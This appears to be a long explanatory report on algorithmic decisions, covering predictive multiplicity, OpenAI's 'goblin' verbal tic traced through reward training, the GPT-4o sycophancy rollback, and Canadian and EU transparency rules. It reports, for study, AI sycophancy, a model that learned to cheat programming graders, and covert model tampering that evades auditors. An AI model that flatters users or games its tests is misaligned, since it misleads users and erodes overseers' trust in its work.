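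The difficulty is that the same minimum would set aside almost half of the cases in the COMPAS data. A stricter agency might abstain whenever any near-best model disagrees. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that the abstention rate would then equal the ambiguity, which was 44% in Marx and colleagues' analysis. An agency that bought software to save staff time may not have enough staff to review that many cases, and a caseworker with two minutes and the same data as the model has little basis for a better decision.

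Frohnapfel and colleagues would let the agency using the system choose the cut-off. They propose showing the agency a "conflict ratio" for each person, which is the share of near-best models that disagree with the majority (0.4 for a 60–40 split). But their tests included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which reached 77.6% on American employment data. Few agencies would regard a model with 68% accuracy as an equal alternative, and some of the conflict may come from including less accurate models.

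When places are scarce, an agency could hold a lottery among candidates whom the evidence can't separate. Suppose a course has ten places, eight applicants are clearly ahead, and the models disagree about the order of the next twenty. Drawing two names from the twenty gives each applicant a 10% chance. The university can give a reason for the draw, whereas a ranking that depends on the random seed only looks like a judgement of merit. The university would still have to decide which applicants count as near-equal and justify that threshold. Singh and Castillo note that the people involved often dislike randomisation. A lottery also makes no sense for an entitlement such as Idaho's disability budgets.

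When the number of places is not fixed, the agency can give people the benefit of the doubt. Marx and colleagues suggest considering a favourable result for anyone who gets conflicting predictions. Singh and Castillo tested a version of this that assigns each prisoner the lowest risk given by any of the similarly accurate models, and found it effective against arbitrariness. But this method misses at least as many future reoffenders as any one of those models would, and outside auditors had already criticised RisCanvi for missing too many.

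An agency can also record why it chose one model over the others. This would have helped in the Dutch student finance case, where nobody had recorded how the agency set its weights. But the agency's reasons may not narrow the choice to one model. When Marx and colleagues broke ties on the COMPAS data by picking the models with the smallest racial gap in accuracy, 102 models were still within one percentage point of the smallest gap.

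A documented reason may also be a pretext. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) describes how a developer could train a model normally and then adjust it to flip one chosen person's result while leaving everyone else's the same. The model would still look accurate, and an auditor who depends on the developer for the data and training records might not notice. Setting the selection rule before anyone sees individual results would make this harder. Keeping the rejected models would let a reviewer check later how those models would have treated a complainant.

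### Models that agree and are all wrong

Every measure in this section compares models with one another rather than with the truth, and Cooper and colleagues point out that a system can be perfectly self-consistent and still inaccurate. Robodebt's averaging would score 1 for self-consistency, because the same income records always produced the same false debt. The kidney multiplier would probably have scored high too, since the pattern behind it would have reappeared in most resamples. Resampling might have caught Idaho's backward coefficients, however, because errors of that kind tend to change from one sample to the next.

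Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain when retraining can help. Fresh runs on the same data will often correct a model's error about a person if it comes from the randomness of training, but not if it comes from the data. Suppose a group of well-qualified people makes up one in 1,000 of the population. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group. Training more models with different seeds would not change that chance, but increasing the sample to 5,000 records would reduce it to 0.7%.

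High agreement can therefore further entrench a shared mistake, because an official who sees 100 models give the same answer has less reason to recheck it.

### What the law offers the person affected

Someone who learns that an equally good model would have accepted her may have no legal claim. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* examines this under Canadian anti-discrimination law, which requires complainants to show that they have a protected characteristic such as race or sex, that they suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in it. Ganesh and colleagues argue that a minority group could meet this test if the choice of model affected its members more than others. They would find it harder to predict results or learn from a rejection, even if the group's overall acceptance rate were fair. The organisation using the model could still try to justify the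 practice.

The argument isn't based on a real case, and its factual premise won't always hold. Ganesh and colleagues found that predictions were more unstable for women in their job-application data, but Cooper and colleagues rarely found a systematic difference between groups.

The gap is wider for a person whose bad luck is unrelated to a protected characteristic. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that if every employer in a sector used one unbiased model and it rejected the same man each time, he would have no discrimination claim, however unfair his position. They suggest that competition law might stop one product from dominating a sector. That could help a job seeker, but it would do little for someone dealing with a public agency that has no competitors.

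The European Union's AI Act comes closer to recognising the individual. Frohnapfel and colleagues read it as requiring providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as overall. The Act's phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that figures for groups are enough. The information would go to regulators and the organisation using the system, and these provisions don't require either to tell an applicant that the models gave different decisions in her case.

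## ChatGPT's goblins: tracing a habit back through training

The two admissions models scored applicants differently because their developers had trained them on different years of data. Training can also give a model a habit that nobody chose. ChatGPT, the American company OpenAI's public chatbot, acquired an unusually visible one. From late 2025 its answers increasingly mentioned goblins, often in unrelated conversations. OpenAI needed two investigations to find the cause, and by then it had started training another model with the same habit.

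### How a reward becomes a habit

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward signal might measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe or whether users like it. OpenAI combines several signals and gives each a weight.

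The score usually applies to the whole answer. If an answer scores well because it is playful and happens to contain an odd word, training makes both the playfulness and the word more likely. Even a slight preference can have a large effect because training applies it many times. If each round made a word 10% more common, twenty rounds would make it almost seven times as common.

The model's answers can then become fine-tuning examples for its successor. This feedback loop is like the one in the police records, except that it carries the habit into a new system.

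### Two investigations

OpenAI published its account, *Where the goblins came from*, on 29 April 2026. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to add those words to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

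OpenAI did not find these numbers especially alarming at the time. That was reasonable if the word was still rare after its use had nearly tripled. OpenAI has not published the underlying rate, so outsiders can't judge how rare the word was.

The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI investigated again, this time splitting ChatGPT's traffic by the personality users had selected. The system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) for one option, "Nerdy", called for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

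Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, while the other 97.5% of responses contained 33.3%. Nerdy therefore had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest. If the first check had separated the responses this way, it might have found the source months earlier, provided the habit was already concentrated in Nerdy responses.

The detection lag was about four months, from the November launch to March 2026, when OpenAI retired the personality. OpenAI considers it possible that the habit began before GPT-5.1, in which case the lag was longer.

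### From the personality to the reward

The high rate of goblin mentions under the Nerdy personality could have had causes other than training. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games, and the prompt itself asked for whimsy. But mentions had also been rising from one model to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training that taught models to follow personality instructions.

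To test this, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare answers from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. Because the task was the same, users' interests could no longer explain the difference. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

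OpenAI does not give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with answers containing the creature words scoring higher in 16 of them. If the words made no difference to the score and the datasets were independent, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. So the pattern is probably real, but its cause is less certain. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and may have scored higher because of that. OpenAI could have distinguished between the two explanations by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word and scoring the same answer again, but it does not report doing so.

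The reward also could not directly explain mentions of goblins outside Nerdy, because OpenAI had applied it only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. Staff therefore tracked how often the word appeared during training, with and without that prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

A proportional rise is easier to overlook when the starting rate is low. Suppose Nerdy begins with 78 goblin mentions per 10,000 responses and ordinary ChatGPT with one. If both rates double, Nerdy gains 78 mentions per 10,000 responses and ordinary ChatGPT gains one. But ordinary ChatGPT produced 39 times as many responses as Nerdy, so it still accounted for a third of all mentions.

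OpenAI concluded that the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from Nerdy to the rest of the model. This caution is appropriate because some other change in training could have raised both rates together.

### How the habit reached the next model

OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. A reward signal favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
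4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model produces the word even more readily.

Staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

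This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the personality, but it doesn't prove that the reused answers carried the habit over. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the faulty reward may still have been active during part of that training.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of spread directly, citing the goblin case as a motivation. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always contained the word "goblin", using the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Then they measured how often the models used the word under that prompt and under others. In a second version of the training, they mixed in replay, meaning answers the original model had given with no added system prompt.

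| Model and training | Goblin rate under the training prompt | Average rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, with replay | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with replay | 64.7% | 5.4% |

How far a habit spread depended on the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models, covering four habits and 15 prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal state from its default. Habits learned under prompts close to the default tended to spread widely, while habits learned under more distinctive prompts tended to stay confined to them. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

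That result counts slightly against OpenAI's explanation, because Nerdy was a distinctive prompt. The nearest equivalent in the experiment, judging by its name, was "Playful Mentor". After goblin training under that prompt, the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with it than the average with other prompts. The gap for the "helpful assistant" prompt was 17 points or less.

But a model's earlier training changed this. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then taught it again under other prompts, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. Some of that drop is unsurprising, since the model already used the word everywhere after the first round. But the first round also made an unrelated habit spread more. When models later learned to agree with users' wrong answers, the gap for that habit fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. If OpenAI's reused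 answers put goblins into its general training, the effects of later personality training may have spread more easily than they would have in a fresh model.

The experiment only loosely resembles ChatGPT's training. It used small models that learned from examples in which every answer contained a goblin, whereas OpenAI's reward just made goblins more likely. The experiment shows that the habit can spread in the way proposed, and that developers may be able to prevent much of the spread by including ordinary answers in the training.

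### Four repairs

OpenAI made four changes, and they act at different points in the loop.

| Repair | What it acts on | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring Nerdy in mid-March 2026 | The setting with most of the mentions | The habit in every other setting |
| Removing the reward signal | The original cause | The habit in models already trained |
| Filtering creature words out of training data | The route into later models | Models already trained, and any related habit without a telltale word |
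| Adding an instruction to Codex for GPT-5.5 | The symptom | The habit itself, and products without the instruction |

Retiring the Nerdy personality had the quickest visible effect. OpenAI attributes a drop in GPT-5.4's goblin mentions to this change, and total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if former Nerdy users then saw them at the ordinary rate. But the change mostly reduced how often the habit showed, because the model still in use had already learned it.

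Removing the reward and filtering the training data are the repairs that address the habit's causes, and OpenAI needed both. Old answers left in the data could have passed on the habit even after the reward was gone, and training would have kept producing new answers that mentioned goblins if the reward had stayed. Filtering also requires some judgement, because some mentions of frogs were legitimate.

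Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, asked the model to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something closer to a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. In response, OpenAI instructed the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

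An instruction like this is easy to add and works at once if the model follows it, but a trained habit can be stronger than an instruction. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tasks by fooling the software that graded them. It cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. Instructions worked better on a model that the researchers had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. A safety prompt cut its acceptance rate from 100% to 26.2%, although the model had accepted none before fine-tuning. OpenAI has given no before-and-after figures for its goblin instruction.

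### After GPT-5.5

OpenAI's account ends in April 2026, before the company had released any model that could show whether removing the cause had worked. OpenAI has replaced its models several times since then. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced on 6 August that new models would replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, and the first GPT-6 models followed in September.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a goblin count for any of them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence available by 1 October and found few comparable measurements of the newest models' verbal habits. It cites OpenAI's September note on stock terminology and awkward phrasing in GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which gives goals and selected examples but no overall rate. One user found GPT-6 Astra's prose dense and tiring, while an early reviewer praised it but still detected an "AI smell".

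The evidence shows that the habit survived into one model after OpenAI retired the personality, but not whether it survived the other repairs. A lack of public complaints about goblins would be weak evidence that the repairs worked, because users may have stopped finding the goblins worth reporting. Users have also noticed other habits, including swearing, which TechRadar covered in *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*.

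### An update withdrawn within days

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had dealt much faster with a more serious fault. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

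OpenAI monitored the update for two days and decided by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

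Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated evaluations and a small user trial looked good. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch process had no evaluation specifically for it. The company launched the model because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial had the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied on what users liked. Wu and colleagues describe experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) with 2,405 participants, in which validating advice made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. The participants still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. A thumbs-up button is a poor way to correct such a fault, because the people affected tend to reward it.

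OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update quickly because the fault had arrived all at once and the previous version was still available. It couldn't do the same with the goblins because GPT-5.4 already had the habit, and going back to a model from before GPT-5.1 would have meant losing several generations of improvements to get rid of a mostly harmless word. A habit that grows a little with each model may never worsen enough in a single step to justify a rollback.

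The rollback did nothing about advice that users had already received. OpenAI's two posts describe no attempt to find or warn people who had acted on it. In the second post, the company promised to treat personality and other behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. A sycophancy test would not have caught the goblins seven months later. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users still found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, although the reporter's own five tests did not support this.

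### Habits without a searchable word

"Goblin" is a nearly ideal marker. Staff could count it in billions of words of text, sort answers by whether they contained it, and delete training examples that used it. Most people also notice the word in an answer about an unrelated topic, such as spreadsheets. Even so, it was included in the first check only because one researcher had happened to see it.

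None of those steps works as easily for sycophancy. "You're right" is a good answer to someone who is right, so an auditor has to check whether the phrase was warranted as well as whether the model used it. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring separately how often a phrase occurs, how often it is unwarranted, and whether the model endorses false beliefs. Anthropic used about 4,000 automated investigations per model to score sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, and the earlier Opus 5 averaged 1.77. These scores depend on which test conversations the auditors chose, which is barely a problem when counting goblins in all of ChatGPT's traffic.

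Rewarding a style can also make a model less accurate. Wu and colleagues summarise work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. On tasks where mistakes mattered, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and they affirmed false beliefs more often. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

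The goblin case makes it plausible that other rewards have produced habits nobody has found, but it can't show how many. The cases that become public will tend to be the easiest to notice. OpenAI's success in tracing this habit is limited evidence that it could trace a subtle bias in medical or financial advice, where staff would first have to agree on what a biased answer looks like.

Almost everything known about the investigation comes from OpenAI, which alone has the traffic, the reward scores and the training data. It published more detail than companies usually do about an embarrassing fault, including the continued rise in GPT-5.5, but nobody outside the company can recalculate the 66.7% or check whether the filter worked. Outsiders did find one piece of evidence themselves, the ban on creatures, which appeared twice in the Codex instructions that OpenAI had published on GitHub, a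 site for sharing code. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the ban was found there earlier in the week that OpenAI explained it.

Researchers can learn more about how a habit developed when a model's developer releases versions from different stages of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses such versions of OLMo 3 and other open models to trace sycophancy through training. With ChatGPT, outsiders can only count words in the finished product, and they need to know which model they are using even to do that. In August 2026, OpenAI was running two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol under the same name, one in ChatGPT and an older one in Codex.

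## Public registers and duties to monitor: Canada and the European Union

Outsiders found OpenAI's ban on goblins because the company had published the instructions that contained it. A government can require its own departments to make similar disclosures. Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to assess the risks of new automated decision systems and publish the results. In November 2025 it also published a list of its AI systems. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the organisations responsible for a high-risk system to monitor it after launch and report serious faults. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

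### How Canada scores a system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes administrative decisions about clients or helps officials make them. It applies to simple rules and regressions as well as machine learning. The senior official in charge of the programme must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before the system goes into use.

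The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce risk, worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls into. The last two columns below show some of the safeguards that applied at each level before the government amended the directive in June 2025.

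| Level | Risk score | Final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | Software may decide alone | None |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | Software may decide alone | None |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | A human must decide | Head of the department |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

At Level II and above, at least one qualified expert must also review the system, and the department must publish the findings and notify the public that it is automating the decision.

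A department can take 15% off its system's risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, or 62 of 77. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. With 61 mitigation points it stays there, but with 62 its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. One mitigation point can therefore determine whether a human has to make the final decision. The Secretariat gives no reason in its guidance for choosing 80% or 15%.

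The guidance also tells officials who don't know an answer to pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It has the opposite effect for risk questions, because a department that never found out whether its mistakes are reversible gets a lower risk score than one that checked and found they are not.

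After launch, the department must monitor the system's outcomes on a schedule, tell clients how to challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system works. It must also update the assessment regularly and whenever the system's function or scope changes. If the software is proprietary, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outside auditors examine it. The pre-June 2025 directive contains no duty to look for people harmed by a past fault.

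Canada's directive exempts some of the systems most likely to contain old, unexamined choices. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes anything developed or bought before April 2020, unless the department has since modified it significantly. It also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, whose founding statute puts it outside the directive, and software that only automates calculations or applies straightforward legal criteria. On a careful reading, Robodebt's averaging would not qualify for this last exemption, because it replaced an official's judgement about whether someone's income had been steady. But it could have passed for a plain calculation, and a department would have had to notice the difference before deciding whether to carry out an assessment.

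### What 409 register entries leave out

An assessment helps people only if they know the system exists. They could find out from the federal AI register, which lists systems across the government. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled the first version from existing material, including published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, and released it to gather feedback.

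In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register, which came from 42 federal bodies. They counted the answers in standard fields such as "primary users" and coded the written descriptions under three headings: the algorithm, the bureaucratic process around it, and the discretion of the staff who use it. One researcher did the first round of coding, and all four then refined it through discussion. They did not measure how often independent coders would have agreed.

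Government employees are the intended users of 86.3% of the systems. At the time of the count, 44% were in development and 39% in production. Departments had built 43.3% themselves, and outside vendors had built 38.1%. Microsoft was connected to 46 systems. According to their entries, 21.4% of the systems use personal information, but 24.4% of entries don't specify their data practices, so the true share may be considerably higher.

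The 86.3% figure describes who operates the software, not whom the results affect. Border officers, for example, use a system called Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost nothing on how officers review a flag, and a traveller can't tell from it whether a flag is advisory or triggers mandatory screening.

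Das and colleagues found similar gaps elsewhere. Entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the results, and many mention no limitations or risk of error, even for tasks such as classification where some error is inevitable. They do not count how many entries have each gap, so their claim that the register "systematically obscures" human discretion depends on their reading of examples. The gaps may be largely due to the register's format, which has fields for capabilities, data sources, developer and results, but apparently none for error rates, human review or appeals.

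The register omits the well-known tool Chinook, at least by name. Immigration officers have used Chinook since 2018 to condense visa files into summaries, and lawyers have complained that the refusals that follow are generic. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and is not AI. The directive could still cover it, because the scope guide lists summarising a client's information for an officer as a covered activity, although Chinook's age might exempt it. A register of "AI" can therefore leave out software that the directive would cover if it were new.

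For some systems, the published assessment adds useful detail. The register includes a model that identifies employment-insurance files where recalculating the benefit would change nothing. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the model scored 30 on an earlier version of the questionnaire and was rated Level I, so neither peer review nor notice was compulsory. Officers recalculate a file if the claimant asks, but a claimant who has had no notice has little reason to ask.

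Das and colleagues cite a tracker from Western University in Ontario in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a published government assessment of this kind. Some of those tools probably fall outside the directive, so 4% is not a compliance rate.

### Visitor visas: published documents and puzzled applicants

For its visitor-visa software, Canada's immigration department published an impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with what applicants wrote online.

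The software sorts applications from abroad by complexity and can decide that an applicant meets the eligibility requirements, but it can't refuse anyone. An officer screens every application for admissibility and makes the final decision. Officers do not see the sorting rules or the software's analysis, which should keep these from influencing them. The model is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that a person can follow. The peer reviewers praised its transparency but suggested experimenting with more complex models. The department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain. In its assessment, the department put the system at Level II and rated its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

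To study the applicants' side, the researchers collected 3,227 posts written between June 2021 and September 2025 on five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, only three of which were specific to visitor visas. The researchers read and hand-coded the roughly 160 posts in those three topics, about 5% of the total.

Many applicants were trying to work out a standard they had never been told. One traveller who declared 1,500 Canadian dollars was refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours, on the grounds of insufficient finances. "Is this not enough?" his friend asked. Others compared waiting times after the official estimate rose from around 210 days to more than 390, or asked whether having an American visa would speed things up. A pregnant woman whose parents had one earlier refusal wanted to know whether to apply again before her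 due date.

The study identifies three mismatches between the documents and these accounts. Auditors can interpret the decision tree, but applicants can't see its criteria. The documents describe uniform rules, while applicants suspect that their passport or country of application makes a difference. The assessment rates the effects as moderate and reversible, although a visa is of little use if it arrives after the birth or the wedding.

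None of this shows that the software caused a refusal or a delay. Officers made the refusals, and the posters rarely mentioned an algorithm. The sample is about 160 posts, and people with a straightforward approval have less reason to write on a forum, so the posts can't establish how common any of these experiences is.

The study is more convincing about how little applicants could learn from the published documents. The assessment gives few details about which personal facts the model uses, what separates the tiers, or how the sorting affects what happens next. Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. It refers to bias tests and other checks, but many of those records are not public. An applicant would learn little from it about whether nationality affects the sorting.

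Because officers don't see the software's analysis, the department is unlikely to learn anything about its sorting rule from applicants' challenges, even successful ones. The study does not discuss this side effect. A refused applicant can challenge the officer's reasons, but the officer can't cite an analysis they never saw. If the software wrongly sends a simple case down the slow route, the applicant may have no decision to appeal. The peer reviewers also endorsed retraining the model every three months, which could create a feedback loop if the new data include approvals that the software produced.

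### What vendors tell public buyers

Departments can disclose only what they know, and what they know about purchased software depends on the seller. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied what vendors tell state and local governments in the United States. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, asks vendors to complete a FactSheet of 23 open questions about their product. The researchers interviewed 19 people from vendors and agencies and scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale.

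Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. Vendors that did give results often described their test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none of them had used a public dataset. A figure such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" is of little use to a buyer, who also can't tell later whether the product has become worse.

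The Coalition publishes many FactSheets in a searchable catalogue, which gives vendors a reason to treat them as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. The Coalition mainly checks whether the answers are complete, not whether they are accurate. Some buyers also asked for little, and one official said she didn't care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem.

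Kuehnert and colleagues still see a use for FactSheets as the start of a conversation. If a vendor writes that it controls bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can ask who does the reviewing and how often they change a result. One official said that a vendor had answered more openly because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it. This is a fair defence of the documents, but an agency needs enough expertise to ask these follow-up questions, and many local governments don't have it.

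Canada's requirement to keep the right to test proprietary software is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what the vendor chooses to write. Barcelona's employment service had no comparable insight into how its job-matching platform worked.

### Can disclosure expose the choice at fault?

A register entry for Idaho's care budgets might have read: "Estimates individual budgets from assessment data using regression. Users: programme staff. Result: consistent budgets." All of it would have been true, but nobody could have learned from it that a neurological impairment lowered the budget. Exposing that choice required the regression coefficients.

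Publishing a rule does not guarantee that anyone will question it. People could see the Dutch student grant criteria and the American kidney multiplier, but not the evidence that would have shown whether either was justified. One test of the information that Australia published about its aged care algorithm in October 2026 is whether it includes such evidence.

Registers are useful because they give outsiders somewhere to start. Das, Tessono and colleagues could point out Chinook's absence only because there was a register to check. A lawyer who might not otherwise have known about Fuzzy Search can now read its entry, name it in an access-to-information request and ask how often its flags are wrong.

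Teresa Scassa, a Canadian law professor, defends the register in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. She stresses how significant a federal register is when there are few official precedents, and points out that the first version was never meant to be the final one. The government asked the public between January and March 2026 what the next version should contain, and planned to publish the results that autumn, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. Planned revision is a good answer to complaints about missing fields, since the government can add them, but a weaker answer to the worry that departments will describe their own systems in flattering terms, because they can do that in any field. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa calls the register a positive development but says it is worth watching whether the government refines and updates it.

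Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, since publishing exactly what makes a traveller look risky would help smugglers. Das, Tessono and colleagues accept that some vagueness about security systems may be deliberate. But visa applicants try to guess the criteria anyway, and Das, Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this can encourage them to misrepresent their circumstances, which gives officers more to verify and delays later applicants. An auditor could examine a sensitive rule without making it public.

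A register entry usually describes how a system is supposed to work, so it may never record a fault that emerges in use. From July to September 2026, the Canadian government consulted on further measures, including ways to track serious incidents involving AI, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026). The European Union has already made tracking such incidents a legal duty.

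### What the EU AI Act requires after launch

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. A public agency that builds the system it uses is both. The duties below mainly concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits, admitting students, recruiting staff and examining visa applications.

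| Duty | Article | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging of events | 12 | Provider |
| Keep the logs for at least six months | 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer, for logs under their control |
| Monitor the system in use; if it presents a risk, suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities | 26(5) | Deployer |
| Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | 72 | Provider |
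| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | 20 | Provider |
| Report a serious incident, normally within 15 days | 73 | Provider, whom the deployer must alert immediately |
| Handle complaints that someone has broken the Act | 85 | Market surveillance authority; any person may complain |
| Explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | 86 | Deployer, at the affected person's request |

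Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, can order an organisation to correct or withdraw a risky system under Article 79. A complaint could therefore lead to correction of the rule itself, a route that Robodebt's tribunal rulings lacked.

Reporting depends largely on someone recognising the fault. Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, and a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Indirect discrimination by the Dutch student finance agency could have qualified. But the 15-day reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and the agency had checked its profile only for direct discrimination and found none, so it would have had nothing to report. A formula that underpays some people without breaching their fundamental rights or seriously harming them might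 not count as a serious incident.

Article 72 is more promising for faults like these because it requires providers to gather evidence actively instead of waiting for complaints. Its weakness is that providers check whether a system still complies with the Act, and deployers monitor it using the provider's instructions. The United Kingdom's liver scheme also had regular monitoring, but its reports contained little about a five-year limit that its designers had chosen on purpose.

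The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short compared with the time it took to find faults in earlier cases. If a fault takes eleven years to find, six months of logs will cover less than a twentieth of that period. Other laws may require an agency to keep its records for longer, but data protection rules also discourage it from keeping personal data that it no longer needs. American hospitals could restore lost waiting time only for patients whose old blood tests they could find. Articles 20 and 79 require corrections to the system, but neither requires an agency to search for the people it has already harmed.

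A right to an explanation would have helped people in Idaho, because someone who learned that her neurological impairment was a main reason for a lower budget would have known at once that something was wrong. When a rule is less absurd, the explanation may only restate it. A Dutch student could have learned that her age, course and distance from her parents made her high risk without learning that the agency had no reliable evidence for two of those three factors.

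The Act's coverage is narrower than Canada's in one important respect, because its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. A recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would almost certainly fall outside this definition, and the Dutch points table might. The Act also creates a public database in which public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use (Articles 49 and 71), but entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section, which would include any European equivalent of Canada's visa software.

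Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the EU AI Act. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required companies with the most powerful models to track and report serious incidents. An odd verbal habit, such as frequently mentioning goblins, would not qualify as a serious incident.

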